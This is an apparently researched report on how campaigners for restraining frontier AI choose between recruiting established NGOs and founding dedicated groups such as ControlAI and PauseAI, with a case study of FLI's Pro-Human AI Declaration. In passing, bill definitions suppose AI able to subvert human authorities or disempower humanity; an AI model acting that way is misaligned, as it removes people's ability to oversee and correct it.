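# Persuading established NGOs or founding new groups to campaign on frontier AI

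## The choice and the organizations involved

People who want governments to restrain the most advanced artificial intelligence can persuade existing humanitarian, human rights, environmental, labour, faith and consumer groups to take up the issue, or they can found groups of their own. Advocates are now doing both. The groups they have founded include the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and PauseAI. The existing groups they approach had members, donors and reputations long before they were asked about AI.

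The decision usually starts with a campaign's demand, such as a ban on developing superintelligence or a pause until a regulator exists. With limited money and perhaps little time, the advocate must decide which organization will sign the letter to the minister and whose staff will write it, follow up and take journalists' calls. The name and the staff can come from different organizations, so a campaign can draw on both an established NGO and a new group.

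Whether advocates have time to persuade an established NGO depends on when they expect superintelligent AI to arrive. ControlAI says on its campaign page, *Superintelligent AI*, that such systems could arrive before 2030. An advocate who believes this has little use for a partner that reviews its priorities every five years, while someone who expects development to take decades can wait for one.

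### Terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work to build stronger ones. Superintelligence means AI that would outperform people at essentially all intellectual tasks. A campaign to pause frontier AI asks companies to stop work they are doing now, while a ban on superintelligence could, depending on the drafting, leave most of their current products on sale.

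A lot depends on how a bill defines superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill in the US Congress, includes any system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That is a far lower bar than beating people at nearly everything, and some systems of 2026 arguably meet it already. The definition also includes any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The equivalent British bill covers systems that can seriously damage national security because they can subvert or circumvent the human authorities in charge, according to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, a law firm's news report. ControlAI drafted that bill, but its website describes superintelligence more loosely, as AI more powerful than any individual,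 company or nation. An NGO whose lawyers review what it signs will want to know which definition the campaign is using.

In this report, an established NGO is a non-governmental organization that had its own mandate, members and donors before it took up frontier AI. The term includes unions and faith bodies. A dedicated organization is a group whose main purpose is to reduce risks from advanced AI.

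Issue adoption is an organization's decision to spend its own staff time, money or name on an issue new to it. Endorsement, which means signing a statement, takes far fewer resources than campaigning, but people easily confuse the two. Mary Robinson, a former President of Ireland and former UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, has endorsed ControlAI's campaign, and the group prints her membership of The Elders, a body of former world leaders, beside her words. Her endorsement is valuable, but it doesn't commit any staff time at The Elders or at any human rights organization. Alex Sobel, a Labour member of the British parliament, described in PoliticsHome joining a "coalition" of more than 125 parliamentarians who support ControlAI's call for binding rules. For most of them that meant signing a statement, but Sobel also took the group's bill into the House of Commons.

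A joint campaign is a coalition with its own name and staff that pursues a shared demand on behalf of its member organizations, which makes it a tighter arrangement than a list of signatories. The nearest precedent is the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which seeks a treaty on autonomous weapons.

### The organizations

The physicist Max Tegmark and four colleagues founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in 2014. It is the oldest of the dedicated organizations discussed here and also the broadest, with programmes on biotechnology and nuclear weapons. In March 2023 it published an open letter asking AI companies to pause the training of their largest models for at least six months. In October 2025 it published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely and strong public support for building it. Sanders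 cited both documents at the start of an earlier bill (U.S. Senate, 2026), introduced on 25 March, to halt the construction of data centres until Congress passes an AI safety law.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) lobbies, produces material for the public and makes grants, so it can fund established NGOs or new groups as well as campaign itself. It looks for allies widely. Its home page shows Tegmark with Pope Leo XIV and at a roundtable hosted by Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, and its recent projects include the Pro-Human AI Declaration, an attempt to unite very different groups behind one text.

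ControlAI, which Andrea Miotti founded in London in 2023, has a much narrower aim. It wants governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence worldwide. Its staff brief lawmakers in Britain, the United States, Canada and Germany, help journalists and online video makers cover the subject, and make it easy for the public to write to their representatives. It also writes legislation. The first stated purpose of its *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, the text behind Sobel's proposal, is to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence within the United Kingdom.

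The software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma started PauseAI in the Netherlands, also in 2023, to campaign for an international pause on training the most powerful AI systems. The group relies on volunteers, who hold protests and lobby politicians, and it has sister organizations in other countries. *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, describes the American one as open to anyone who is worried about AI, for whatever reason, and accepts the group's proposed solutions. PauseAI forbids its members to do anything illegal. Its protests have often been very small, which Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has explained by saying that people who truly understand the issue "tend to not like protesting."

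The Center for AI Safety is the least like a campaign group. Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang founded it in San Francisco in 2022, and much of its work is technical research and training other researchers. Campaigners know it best for a one-sentence statement it published in May 2023, signed by hundreds of scientists and company leaders, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement proposes no policy, which helps explain why the heads of the leading AI companies could sign it. The Center's lobbying arm has backed specific legislation, co-sponsoring SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of large models that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

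The established groups are harder to list, because campaigners approach kinds of organization more than particular ones. Unions have members with jobs at stake and the power to strike, and Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023 partly to win limits on AI. Religious organizations have congregations and a moral vocabulary. Humanitarian and human rights organizations know how to lobby for treaties, consumer groups know the regulators, and environmental groups have local activists, some of whom already oppose data centres. Most of these groups became involved in AI because of a harm close to their existing work. Transformer found little cohesion among striking screenwriters, residents who object to a data centre and researchers who write reports about the singularity, the point at which AI progress would escape human control.

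### The politics of late 2026

Lawmakers in Washington and London have introduced bills to ban superintelligence, but neither government supports a ban. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled theirs on 23 September 2026. It would ban superintelligence permanently, pause advanced AI development until a new federal department has written safety rules, and set prison terms of up to 20 years for offenders. Some employees of leading AI companies back the bill, but ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026), an Associated Press report, described it as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. It lapses in early January if Congress has not passed it by then. In Britain, Sobel introduced the ControlAI bill on 8 September. Three days later, more than 70 members of the two houses of parliament,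 including 15 former ministers, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham in support, and the government answered that the bill was not the right approach, according to Stan (2026) in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. Burnham has since taken up some of the campaigners' language. In a speech to a parliamentary committee on 30 November, published by the Prime Minister's Office as *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he said that humans must always keep control of AI, proposed four international guardrails that do not include a ban, and promised to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. President Trump has chosen self-regulation. On 29 September he and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page pact on internal controls and outside audits. Basu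 (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed it up as an instruction to "police yourselves." The companies have until 31 December to hire an external auditor and until 31 January to put minimum internal standards in place, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report.

A campaign for a ban already has sponsors and draft laws, but no government backing. Smaller demands may get a quicker hearing, at least in London. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that ministers were still considering narrower measures against risks to national security. This affects the choice of who should campaign, since a cautious charity might readily press Burnham to turn the guardrails into law but refuse to ask for prison sentences for AI developers. Timing matters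 too. Britain holds the G20 presidency in 2027, and an organization that needs eighteen months to decide whether AI falls within its mandate will miss most of that year.

### Four ways to compare the routes

Four criteria recur in the following chapters: credibility, speed, message control and the risk of goal dilution. None automatically favours either route.

Credibility is whether officials, journalists and the public believe the speaker. An established NGO has spent decades earning its reputation, but on other issues, such as refugees or rivers, and a dedicated organization's staff will usually know far more about AI. One group's reputation can also affect another's. The researcher Anton Leicht, whom Transformer quotes, fears that a popular movement would leave serious AI safety groups open to association with "perceived crackpot protesters."

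A new group may not be faster than an established NGO. Its founder can start work without asking a board or a members' conference for permission, but then has to find donors, staff and an audience, which an established NGO has from the day it agrees to campaign. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, takes hope from how quickly the British abolitionists changed the public's mind. But Parliament didn't outlaw the slave trade until twenty years after the Committee for the Abolition of the Slave Trade was founded in 1787, and slavery itself lasted about three decades more.

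Message control is the power to decide what a campaign says and asks for. A dedicated organization has this control by default, at least while it stays small. If it grows into an open volunteer movement, it may have less control than a partnership with a disciplined NGO that clears every press release. Transformer points out that the wider a movement's appeal, the less anyone can control what individuals do in its name.

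Goal dilution happens when adding partners or purposes weakens or crowds out the original demand, and it can occur even when the advocate still speaks for the campaign. Established groups bring other purposes, and Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works in AI, told Transformer that an alliance with broader anti-AI groups would "be overwhelmed by passionate people" who misunderstand the problem. His example was data centres' water use, where the two camps disagree even about the facts. Dedicated organizations can also dilute a demand without any partners if they broaden their own agenda to attract supporters and donors. An established NGO with a strict mandate, by contrast, may agree to one narrow request and leave it unchanged.

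The criteria also conflict. The most credible partner often has the slowest committee and the firmest views on wording, and an advocate who insists on full control of the text will probably get fewer and smaller partners. How to weigh the criteria depends on the demand and on how soon the advocate thinks it has to succeed.

### Combining the routes

An advocate can combine the two approaches. A dedicated organization can draft the demand, supply the expertise and then look for established groups to carry it to their members, or a funder can pay for a specialist post inside a union or a church. Several organizations can also set up a joint campaign, or stay separate and agree only on the aim. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest, described the climate movement to Transformer in roughly this last way, saying that its members disagree about a great deal and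 use very different tactics but all want to slow and reverse global heating. She thinks groups worried about AI might find a similar common aim if they met regularly, though many people working on AI safety doubt it.

Combining the two approaches also has drawbacks. Senior staff who are courting a partner have less time to brief lawmakers, and a new group with no record has little to offer an established one. The abolitionists had an easier start than most. They founded a dedicated committee in 1787, but nine of its twelve founders were Quakers, who could call on a religious society that had petitioned Parliament against the slave trade four years earlier.

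## Judging which established groups could adopt the issue

Few organizations are as ready to take up frontier AI as the Quakers were to take up abolition, so advocates need to work out which ones plausibly could before spending months on meetings. Much of the useful evidence comes from Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst who has long studied why NGOs adopt some causes and ignore others.

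### Carpenter's research

For *Studying Issue (Non)-Adoption in Transnational Advocacy Networks* (2007), Carpenter held focus groups with humanitarian practitioners about the stigma faced by children born of wartime rape, a cause that had attracted little advocacy. She concluded that whether an issue was adopted depended mainly on relations between networks of organizations, and less on what went on inside any one of them.

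In a later project, Carpenter and her colleagues studied what she calls the human security network: NGOs, UN agencies, governments and think-tanks that work on peace, development, human rights, health and the environment. They used surveys and an analysis of advocacy websites to map the network's issues, which included child soldiers but not gang violence or traffic accidents. They then asked practitioners in focus groups how they chose issues in general and what they thought of particular neglected ones.

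*Explaining the Advocacy Agenda* (2014) lists five sets of factors that participants named: the person promoting the issue, the organization asked to adopt it, the political context, the issue itself, and relations within the network. When participants judged specific issues, they cited the last two far more consistently. According to a plain-language summary of the project on Grantome, a database of research grants, practitioners who were asked in the abstract said that what donors, governments or the media cared about mattered more than moral merit. When faced with an actual neglected issue, they objected that it was too controversial, too hard to measure, or in conflict with something the network already championed. An advocate who asks a charity's director how the charity sets its priorities will probably hear the first kind of answer, so it is more useful to present the specific demand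 and listen to the objection.

Gatekeepers are well-connected NGOs whose adoption of an issue leads others to treat it as legitimate. Carpenter (2011) argued in *Vetting the Advocacy Agenda* that they have more influence than states, or the people who first raise the alarm, over which weapons campaigners try to ban. Autonomous weapons became her main example. She recounted on the political science blog Duck of Minerva that a disarmament specialist told her in 2009, "You don't need a norm for science fiction." Four years later, 29 organizations had joined a campaign, after the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had raised the subject and Human Rights Watch had called for a ban.

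In *Targeting Lethal Weapons*, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen (2019) dispute this account. They compared six disarmament campaigns, using links between websites, interviews with campaigners and the campaigners' career histories, and found that the supposed gatekeepers often joined late. The ICRC, for instance, endorsed a ban on landmines in February 1994, sixteen months after six NGOs had formed the campaign's steering committee. On autonomous weapons, they point out that the ICRC president's speech was lukewarm and mentioned possible humanitarian advantages, and that Human Rights Watch began work on the issue only after Article 36, a new and much smaller group, had publicly called for a ban. They think campaigns start when experienced staff become available after the previous one, and when organizations fear that a rival will define the next big issue.

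The dates give some support to both Carpenter and her critics. The subject first appeared in a Human Rights Watch planning memo one month after the ICRC president's speech, which fits Carpenter's account. But colleagues then passed the memo around without urgency until Article 36 acted, as her critics would expect. An advocate can use both accounts by trying to persuade the big organization while looking for a small one, or a single well-connected campaigner between projects, to act first.

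These findings carry over to AI only in part. Carpenter studied human security organizations, and a union with elected leaders or a church with a settled doctrine may decide quite differently. Her focus groups also recorded only the reasons participants gave, which varied with how the researchers put the question. Most importantly, organizations that refuse an issue can later change their minds, so anyone who ruled out Human Rights Watch in 2009 would have been wrong by 2012.

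### Five questions to ask first

With those cautions, an advocate can turn the findings into a short screening test.

1. Is there a hook in the mandate? The Grantome summary advises people with a new cause to show that it fits the mandate of at least one set of organizations in the network, without undercutting work elsewhere.
2. Are there identifiable victims? Practitioners balk at problems they can't measure, and campaigners have often favoured issues that involve direct harm to vulnerable people.
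3. Is there a clear culprit and a clear remedy? A campaign needs a message that fits in one line.
4. Would members and donors accept it? This is where controversy matters, along with competition for money and attention from the group's current campaigns.
5. Have peers moved first? One respected organization in the same field may be worth more than a dozen outside it.

The demand to ban superintelligence does well on the third question, because a few companies are trying to build it and the remedy is to stop them. It does badly on the second because superintelligence hasn't hurt anyone yet, but that need not prevent groups from adopting the issue. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen note that the killer robots campaign began with no victims, no simple message and no government sponsor, when two other weapons campaigns were already competing for the same activists. A group's mandate and the behaviour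 of its peers probably deserve the most weight.

### Humanitarian and disarmament groups

The ICRC already works on one use of AI. In June 2026 it asked states to use that November's review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons to open negotiations on autonomous weapons. An accompanying article, *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, describes them as "no longer a distant threat." Seventeen years after the remark about science fiction, the issue is now tied to the laws of war and to weapons already in use.

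The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) could more easily back a rule that keeps AI away from weapons of mass destruction than a general ban on developing superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute's Pro-Human AI Declaration already has wording for such a rule. *Say No To Reckless AI*, by the campaign group Ekō, reproduces part of the declaration, including a clause against designing AI systems that can control these weapons. The ICRC would probably resist a general ban because it would take the organization from the conduct of war into the regulation of civilian industry, in countries whose cooperation it needs in war zones.

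Human Rights Watch has a wider mandate but works in a similar way. When the group took up killer robots, Carpenter observed on Duck of Minerva that its mandate requires it to argue from human rights and humanitarian law, and that its culture directs it towards protecting civilians. Mary Wareham, who coordinated the campaign there, told Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen that her organization does "humanitarian disarmament", not arms control. An advocate who can't use existing law to describe frontier AI as a threat to civilians should expect the group to decline.

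### Human and digital rights groups

Rights groups that work on AI are harder to recruit for a campaign about the future because they already have many victims to campaign for, such as people misidentified by the police or denied medical care because of an algorithm. But they can still be interested. Fight for the Future, an American digital rights group, has campaigned against AI in surveillance and war. On 14 September 2026, in a week when the heads of leading AI companies were calling for a pause, it published a statement titled *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously*. Its director, Evan Greer, said that the industry could not regulate itself but that people should believe its warnings. Greer called for strict regulation that punishes harm already done "while also preventing future harm."

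On that evidence, Fight for the Future could back binding rules, legal liability and outside oversight of frontier developers. It would resist a pause designed by the companies, or any law that excused their past conduct. Enforcement might also be a problem, because the agency that Sanders and Casar propose in their superintelligence bill would monitor frontier systems throughout their lifecycle, and longtime opponents of surveillance will want to know whose computers that includes.

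Some researchers close to these groups object to the whole idea of AI safety. *Whose Safety?* (Silva 2026), written with Serena Oduro of the research institute Data & Society, argues that the field has drawn political attention away from the harm AI does now, especially to Black people. Silva and Oduro used language models to classify the abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers grew from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent of the total and overtook ethics papers, but only 11 per cent of safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78 per cent of ethics papers. The definitions explain part of that gap, since the study classed a paper as ethics when its main subject was harm to people and groups. They less easily explain why only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race.

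The same paper quotes Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, who said in 2023 that after extinction "all these other issues cease to even matter." To an organization founded to work on those other issues, that sounds like a request to give up its mandate. Carpenter's practitioners gave this sort of clash with existing concerns as a reason to refuse. A narrower request would be better received. Silva and Oduro complain that most of AI companies' published safety frameworks set no threshold for discrimination, with Nvidia's and Cohere's as exceptions. A rights group might support compulsory testing of frontier models if the tests covered discrimination as well as biological weapons and loss of control, though the advocate would then have a longer list to defend.

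### Unions

Unions exist to protect people's work, so they have an obvious reason to take up the issue if AI companies aim to build systems that can do most of that work. The American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, have all signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). By signing, they endorsed the same conditional ban that the October 2025 statement on superintelligence called for. The declaration also attacks a race to replace people "in most jobs and decision-making roles," which may well be why they signed.

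These are endorsements, and the institute's signature doesn't bind the federation's member unions, whose interests differ. Teachers and actors may see AI as competition, but electricians and construction workers are earning good money building data centres, so their unions have strong reason to oppose a halt to construction. Unions in general look like promising supporters of rules that keep humans in charge of decisions, and possibly of a conditional ban on superintelligence. Their support is less certain once they have won something for their members. For example, a contract that stops a studio from replacing its writers can fully satisfy the writers' union without slowing the development of the next model.

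### Faith, consumer and child-safety groups

Religious bodies may be the least deterred by the lack of victims, because they are used to arguing about what human beings are for. Pope Leo XIV warned of AI's risks to humanity in his first encyclical, in May 2026. His adviser on AI, Paolo Benanti, had already signed the Future of Life Institute's call to prohibit superintelligence, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. Benanti's signature does not commit the Catholic Church to anything, but it identifies him as someone advocates could contact. Two organizations, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the G20 Interfaith Forum Association, went further and signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration as organizations.

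Churches could probably support a statement of principle, even a strong one, more readily than a particular bill. A pastor with a conservative congregation might fully agree with a statement on human dignity but not want to be seen lobbying for a bill by Bernie Sanders and a Democratic colleague.

Consumer groups tend to be more practical. The Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Statement on the "Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026"* opposed the bill in Congress, arguing that it would leave companies free to do as they liked and often stop states from protecting their residents. Ben Winters, who directs the federation's work on AI, said Americans wanted laws to protect "their data, pocketbooks, livelihood, and communities." A campaign to stop Congress from overriding state safety laws would suit the federation. His list doesn't include extinction, and the federation would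 probably resist spending much on a superintelligence ban, particularly if the ban's sponsors offered to trade away state laws to get it.

Ekō, which campaigns online against corporate abuses, went further. Its page *Stop the Race to Replace Humans* (2026) asks the public to sign the Pro-Human AI Declaration because AI "is reshaping every issue we care about," from children's screen addiction to energy bills. A group that already campaigns against large companies can take up frontier AI without first accepting a theory about how superintelligence would behave.

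Child-safety groups can also point to a culprit, and the victims they represent attract the most sympathy. Parents RISE! and David's Legacy Foundation have signed the declaration too. The obvious demand to propose to these groups is independent testing before public release, which would cover both chatbots that harm teenagers and models with dangerous capabilities. The groups would have good reason to resist any deal that postponed protection for children in return for controls on the most advanced systems.

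### Environmental groups and data centres

Environmental groups are the most valuable to win over, because so many of them already oppose the industry's expansion. In December 2025, more than 230 of them, including Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth, demanded a national moratorium on new American data centres, citing rising electricity bills and the climate (Milman, 2025, *More than 200 environmental groups demand halt to new US data centers*). The following March, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a data centre bill. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, also presented the bill as a pause in AI development "to ensure the safety of humanity." An advocate might hope that groups that join over water and power use would go on to support limits on AI capability.

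Most of these groups have so far kept to their own subjects. On its *Data Centers* page, the Sierra Club says technology companies should pay for the electricity they use and any growth in data centres should meet "a public interest standard." In a report of 16 November 2026, it warned that without guardrails data centres could undo fifteen years of climate progress. Its Kansas chapter belongs to a coalition that called in September for a moratorium on data centres, but only until there are rules to protect residents' health, safety and welfare (*WEALTH Coalition Demands Data Center Moratorium Pending Adoption of Guardrails*, 2026). The National Wildlife Federation's *Data Centers* (2026), a resolution on its affiliates' website, is about lost habitat and blocked migration routes. Turtle Island Restoration Network, a small marine conservation group, went a little further. Its *Statement from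 TIRN on the Impact of AI Data Centers* supports the moratorium bill and calls for a halt to the reckless expansion of AI without "strong ethical guard ..." although it accepts that the technology is not going away.

Food & Water Watch, which campaigns on food, clean water and the climate, has fully adopted the issue. Its appeal *Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, written around the launch of the Sanders and Casar bill, asks supporters to tell Congress that AI could wipe out humanity. The group has also paid to put a petition, *Congress: Sponsor the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, before readers of the liberal website Daily Kos, which counts as adoption because it costs the group money. On 13 November two of its staff followed up with an article, *It's Time to Slam the Brakes on Advanced AI* (2026), whose title resembles PauseAI's messaging.

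Being able to blame the same people for both problems seems to have been enough for the group to take up superintelligence, and it didn't stretch its argument about water to do so. In its appeal for the data centre moratorium, *Congress: No New Data Centers!*, the group says that AI in the United States could use more water than 18.5 million households, and doesn't mention superintelligence. In its superintelligence appeal, it gives no figures for water or power. It quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic on the dangers of AI, then tells supporters that "these are the exact same people" who are ruining communities with dirty data centres. The group still filed its November article under data centres, and its website has no separate heading for advanced AI.

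One case is weak evidence that other groups will follow. Food & Water Watch is well placed to persuade them, since it publicizes joint letters for much of the movement, and if Carpenter is right about gatekeepers, its example might influence them considerably. But on 5 November, six weeks after the superintelligence bill appeared, Gladstone (2026) announced in *160+ Groups to Congress* that a large coalition wanted limits on where companies may build, with no loosening of permit rules and no AI data centres on public land.

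An advocate can quickly find out how far a group would go by asking whether it would still object to a data centre that ran on clean power, used little water and paid its own bills. Food & Water Watch presumably would, because it has asked for a halt to advanced AI on other grounds. The Sierra Club's published conditions suggest that it might not, and a company rich enough to meet them could remove the club's objection without slowing its training of AI models.

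## Winning an established group's support

Once an advocate has found groups that might say yes, persuading them usually takes months and some compromise. The best-documented attempt on frontier AI is the Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) hired people who knew the groups it wanted, met their leaders in private, brought some of them into the drafting and had the result ratified at a large meeting. Then it published the text and looked for partners who would campaign for it. Other advocates could sensibly follow the same order, because each step requires slightly more of the partner than the one before, though each also requires the advocate to give something up.

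### Hiring from the constituency

By January 2026 FLI employed at least three people to work with religious groups or unions. Brian Boyd, a moral theologian, was its US faith liaison; Will Jones led its religious engagement; and Wes McEnany did labour outreach. According to his biography on the event page for the meeting that ratified *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, Boyd's role is to be "a resource for the religious." He tells them how AI is likely to affect their congregations, puts them in touch with other people and collaborates with them on projects.

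The partner gets free expertise from someone who already knows how a diocese or a union local works. FLI provides this from a staff of just over 35, according to Hardin (2026), *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, the press release that announced the declaration. FLI also loses a little control, since a good liaison will sometimes take the partner's side in internal arguments. But liaisons bring contacts. Boyd, for example, is also a consultant to The New Atlantis, a journal about technology and society that later endorsed the declaration, and he may well have had something to do with the endorsement.

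Campaigners risk treating a constituency as a means to an end. Jones wrote in his own biography that religious groups offered "a good set of potential communities (and influential avenues for change)." That is honest, but a pastor reading it might wonder whether FLI wanted his opinion or just his congregation. In *Keep the Future Human*, an account of the meeting for the G20 Interfaith Forum, Richardson reports that many religious communities feel unprepared to deal with AI. Participants stressed the need to listen to these communities' worries about young people, jobs and powerlessness. A liaison will probably get further by starting with those worries than with superintelligence.

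### Meeting in private

Max Tegmark, FLI's co-founder, did much of the inviting himself. He had talked with Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, for months beforehand, according to Nguyen's (2026) article in The Verge, *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*. FLI tried out the idea at a meeting in Manhattan, and then about 90 people gathered in New Orleans. Nguyen dates the New Orleans meeting to early January, but FLI's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* gives 26 to 28 January, which is more likely to be right.

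The guests didn't know who else was coming until they walked into the room. They met under the Chatham House rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. A conservative researcher could find out what a union organizer thought about chatbots without first having to justify the meeting to donors. The secrecy also meant that FLI gave up some weeks of publicity, and that the groups' members had no say until their leaders had more or less agreed. It didn't last, because although FLI kept the guest list private, its event page, with the names of 100 people, is on the open web. Advocates who promise confidentiality should check afterwards what their own websites disclose.

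FLI deliberately invited nobody from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky, who directs its futures programme, told Nguyen that corporate interests had come to dominate other events because of their size and money. FLI had done the opposite in 2017, when Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis all backed its 23 Asilomar principles for AI research. Leaving the companies out in 2026 appealed to unions and bereaved parents who were already fighting them, but it meant FLI could not present the new principles as accepted by the industry. It also did nothing to soften FLI's critics. According to an AFP report in Dawn, major figures in Silicon Valley and the White House call the institute's work "AI doomerism." Partners who sign the principles take on a little of that reputation.

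### Drafting and ratifying

People rarely disown a text they helped to write. Hardin describes a declaration written over several in-person workshops and finalized after the coalition met in New Orleans to ratify it. Weingarten helped draft it but couldn't get to New Orleans. She told Nguyen that FLI's outlook was remarkably close to her union's "common sense guardrails" for AI in schools, so she could sign without asking teachers to accept a new theory of risk.

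FLI also built the discussion around its guests' concerns. Richardson describes sessions on whether AI would concentrate wealth and power, whether it would improve or erode human dignity, and how it would affect personal freedom and privacy. Three of the declaration's five headings cover nearly the same topics. As a result, the text grew to 33 principles, one of which is the conditional ban on superintelligence.

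In the published text, FLI puts only its own name under the preamble, and the signatories then "agree with the spirit" of the principles. A church can therefore sign without adopting FLI's account of a "race to replace" people or defending every principle word for word. This is a clever way to share authorship, but it commits signatories to little. An advocate who later asks a signatory to lobby for one particular principle may be told that the group agreed only with the spirit of it.

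At least 94 per cent of those present approved each principle, which is not very surprising, since they had all accepted an invitation to an event called Keep the Future Human. FLI evidently didn't give each partner a veto, because a few people objected to something that stayed in. Vetoes would probably have reduced the text to platitudes. Joe Allen, a former correspondent for Steve Bannon's *War Room* show, told Nguyen he was surprised how quickly people agreed that AI should not have legal personhood and that companies should not profit from children's emotional attachment to it. Meeting in person let Allen and union representatives watch each other agree, which they could not have done if FLI had sent a draft round by email.

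### Publishing

FLI published the declaration on 4 March 2026, five weeks after the meeting. More than 40 organizations backed it, according to the NBC News article *Pro-human AI declaration brings together unlikely group calling for trustworthy tech*.

The main attraction for each group was the presence of the others. Weingarten told Nguyen that her union could perhaps have pressed for child safety alone, but that lawmakers would be more nervous if several unions, religious organizations and some allies from the other party asked together. FLI also gave leaders a poll to show their boards, published with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*. In the poll of 1,004 likely voters, 69 per cent wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe and 73 per cent wanted children protected from manipulative AI. An advocacy group's own poll deserves some suspicion, but a union president may only need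 enough evidence to feel confident that the members won't revolt.

In return, each group had to appear beside people whom many of its members dislike. The signers included both Bannon and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. Leaders who had met the other side in New Orleans could at least explain why they had signed together.

FLI took a different risk by announcing who had signed. Relying on information from FLI, The Verge first reported that the AFL-CIO union federation had signed. It had to publish a correction because the signatory was the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a separate entity. Mistakes like this can lose a federation's goodwill before anyone has asked it for anything, so it is worth sending each partner the exact line that will appear under its name.

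### Who attended and who signed

Comparing the event page with the list of endorsers shows which groups from the meeting went on to sign the declaration. Of the 100 people listed on the event page, twelve worked for FLI and six for Worldview Studio, the firm that helped to run the meeting. The other 82 came from 73 organizations, counting Common Cause and its California branch as one. By 12 May 2026, 29 of the 73 had endorsed the declaration as organizations. At least 20 others had not, though someone from each had signed personally. Some of the 73, such as universities and magazines, were never likely to sign.

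A group's presence at the meeting is weak evidence that it supports the declaration. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had its head of analytics there, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) had the director of its AI and human rights programme. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think-tank, had two people there, and Demand Progress, a progressive campaign group, had its adviser on AI policy. Only Demand Progress was on the list of signatories by 12 May, through its education fund. Employees can attend a meeting out of professional interest without committing their employer to anything, and a head of analytics probably doesn't decide what the ACLU signs. The other three groups may have endorsed the declaration since, because FLI keeps it open for signature, so anyone citing their absence should check the current list.

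A reader could have guessed from the biographies how two of these groups would respond. Demand Progress's adviser wrote that the organization thinks everyone worried about AI is on the same side, whatever their reason, and that the quarrel between AI ethics and AI safety helps neither. EPIC's director wrote that she works on how AI systems "as they currently exist" affect people's lives. EPIC does sign statements about AI, including a different joint statement that Friends of the Earth, Fight for the Future and Demand Progress's education fund also signed. It was published by the AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the industry. An advocate who wants EPIC's support would probably have to begin with present harm.

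A representative's rank mattered less than one might expect. The executive director of ParentsTogether, which says it reaches a third of American parents each year, was in New Orleans, but the group was not on the list in May.

The total number of endorsers had grown to about 300 by then, but most of the newcomers add little. They include a home builder, a maker of guitar pickups and a German network for research on extraterrestrial intelligence. FLI, ControlAI and PauseAI are also on the list, but they are dedicated to AI, so their endorsements say little about winning over other groups. The groups that already had their own members or mandate showed the following pattern.

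| Type of group | Endorsed by 12 May 2026 | Not on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Unions | American Federation of Teachers, SAG-AFTRA, AFL-CIO Tech Institute | AFL-CIO |
| Faith | Congress of Christian Leaders, G20 Interfaith Forum Association, Faith Matters | National Association of Evangelicals, Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints |
| Consumer and democracy | Public Citizen, Common Cause, Demand Progress Education Fund | Consumer Federation of America |
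| Children and families | Parents RISE!, David's Legacy Foundation, Heat Initiative, Institute for Family Studies | ParentsTogether, Parents SOS |
| Human and digital rights | Center for AI and Digital Policy, Tech Justice Law | ACLU, EPIC, Amnesty International |
| Humanitarian | No large organization | ICRC, Plan International USA |
| Environmental | North Carolina Environmental Justice Network | Sierra Club, Friends of the Earth, Food & Water Watch |

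Broadly, unions, faith bodies, consumer groups and child-safety groups came, while the large humanitarian, human rights and environmental NGOs stayed away. But this slightly overstates FLI's success with the first set of groups, because where a big institution had a natural interest, a smaller related body often signed instead. The AFL-CIO's technology institute signed, as did Organized Intelligence, which brings together Latter-day Saint voices on AI. The Latter-day Saint church did not sign, although its AI governance lead was in New Orleans.

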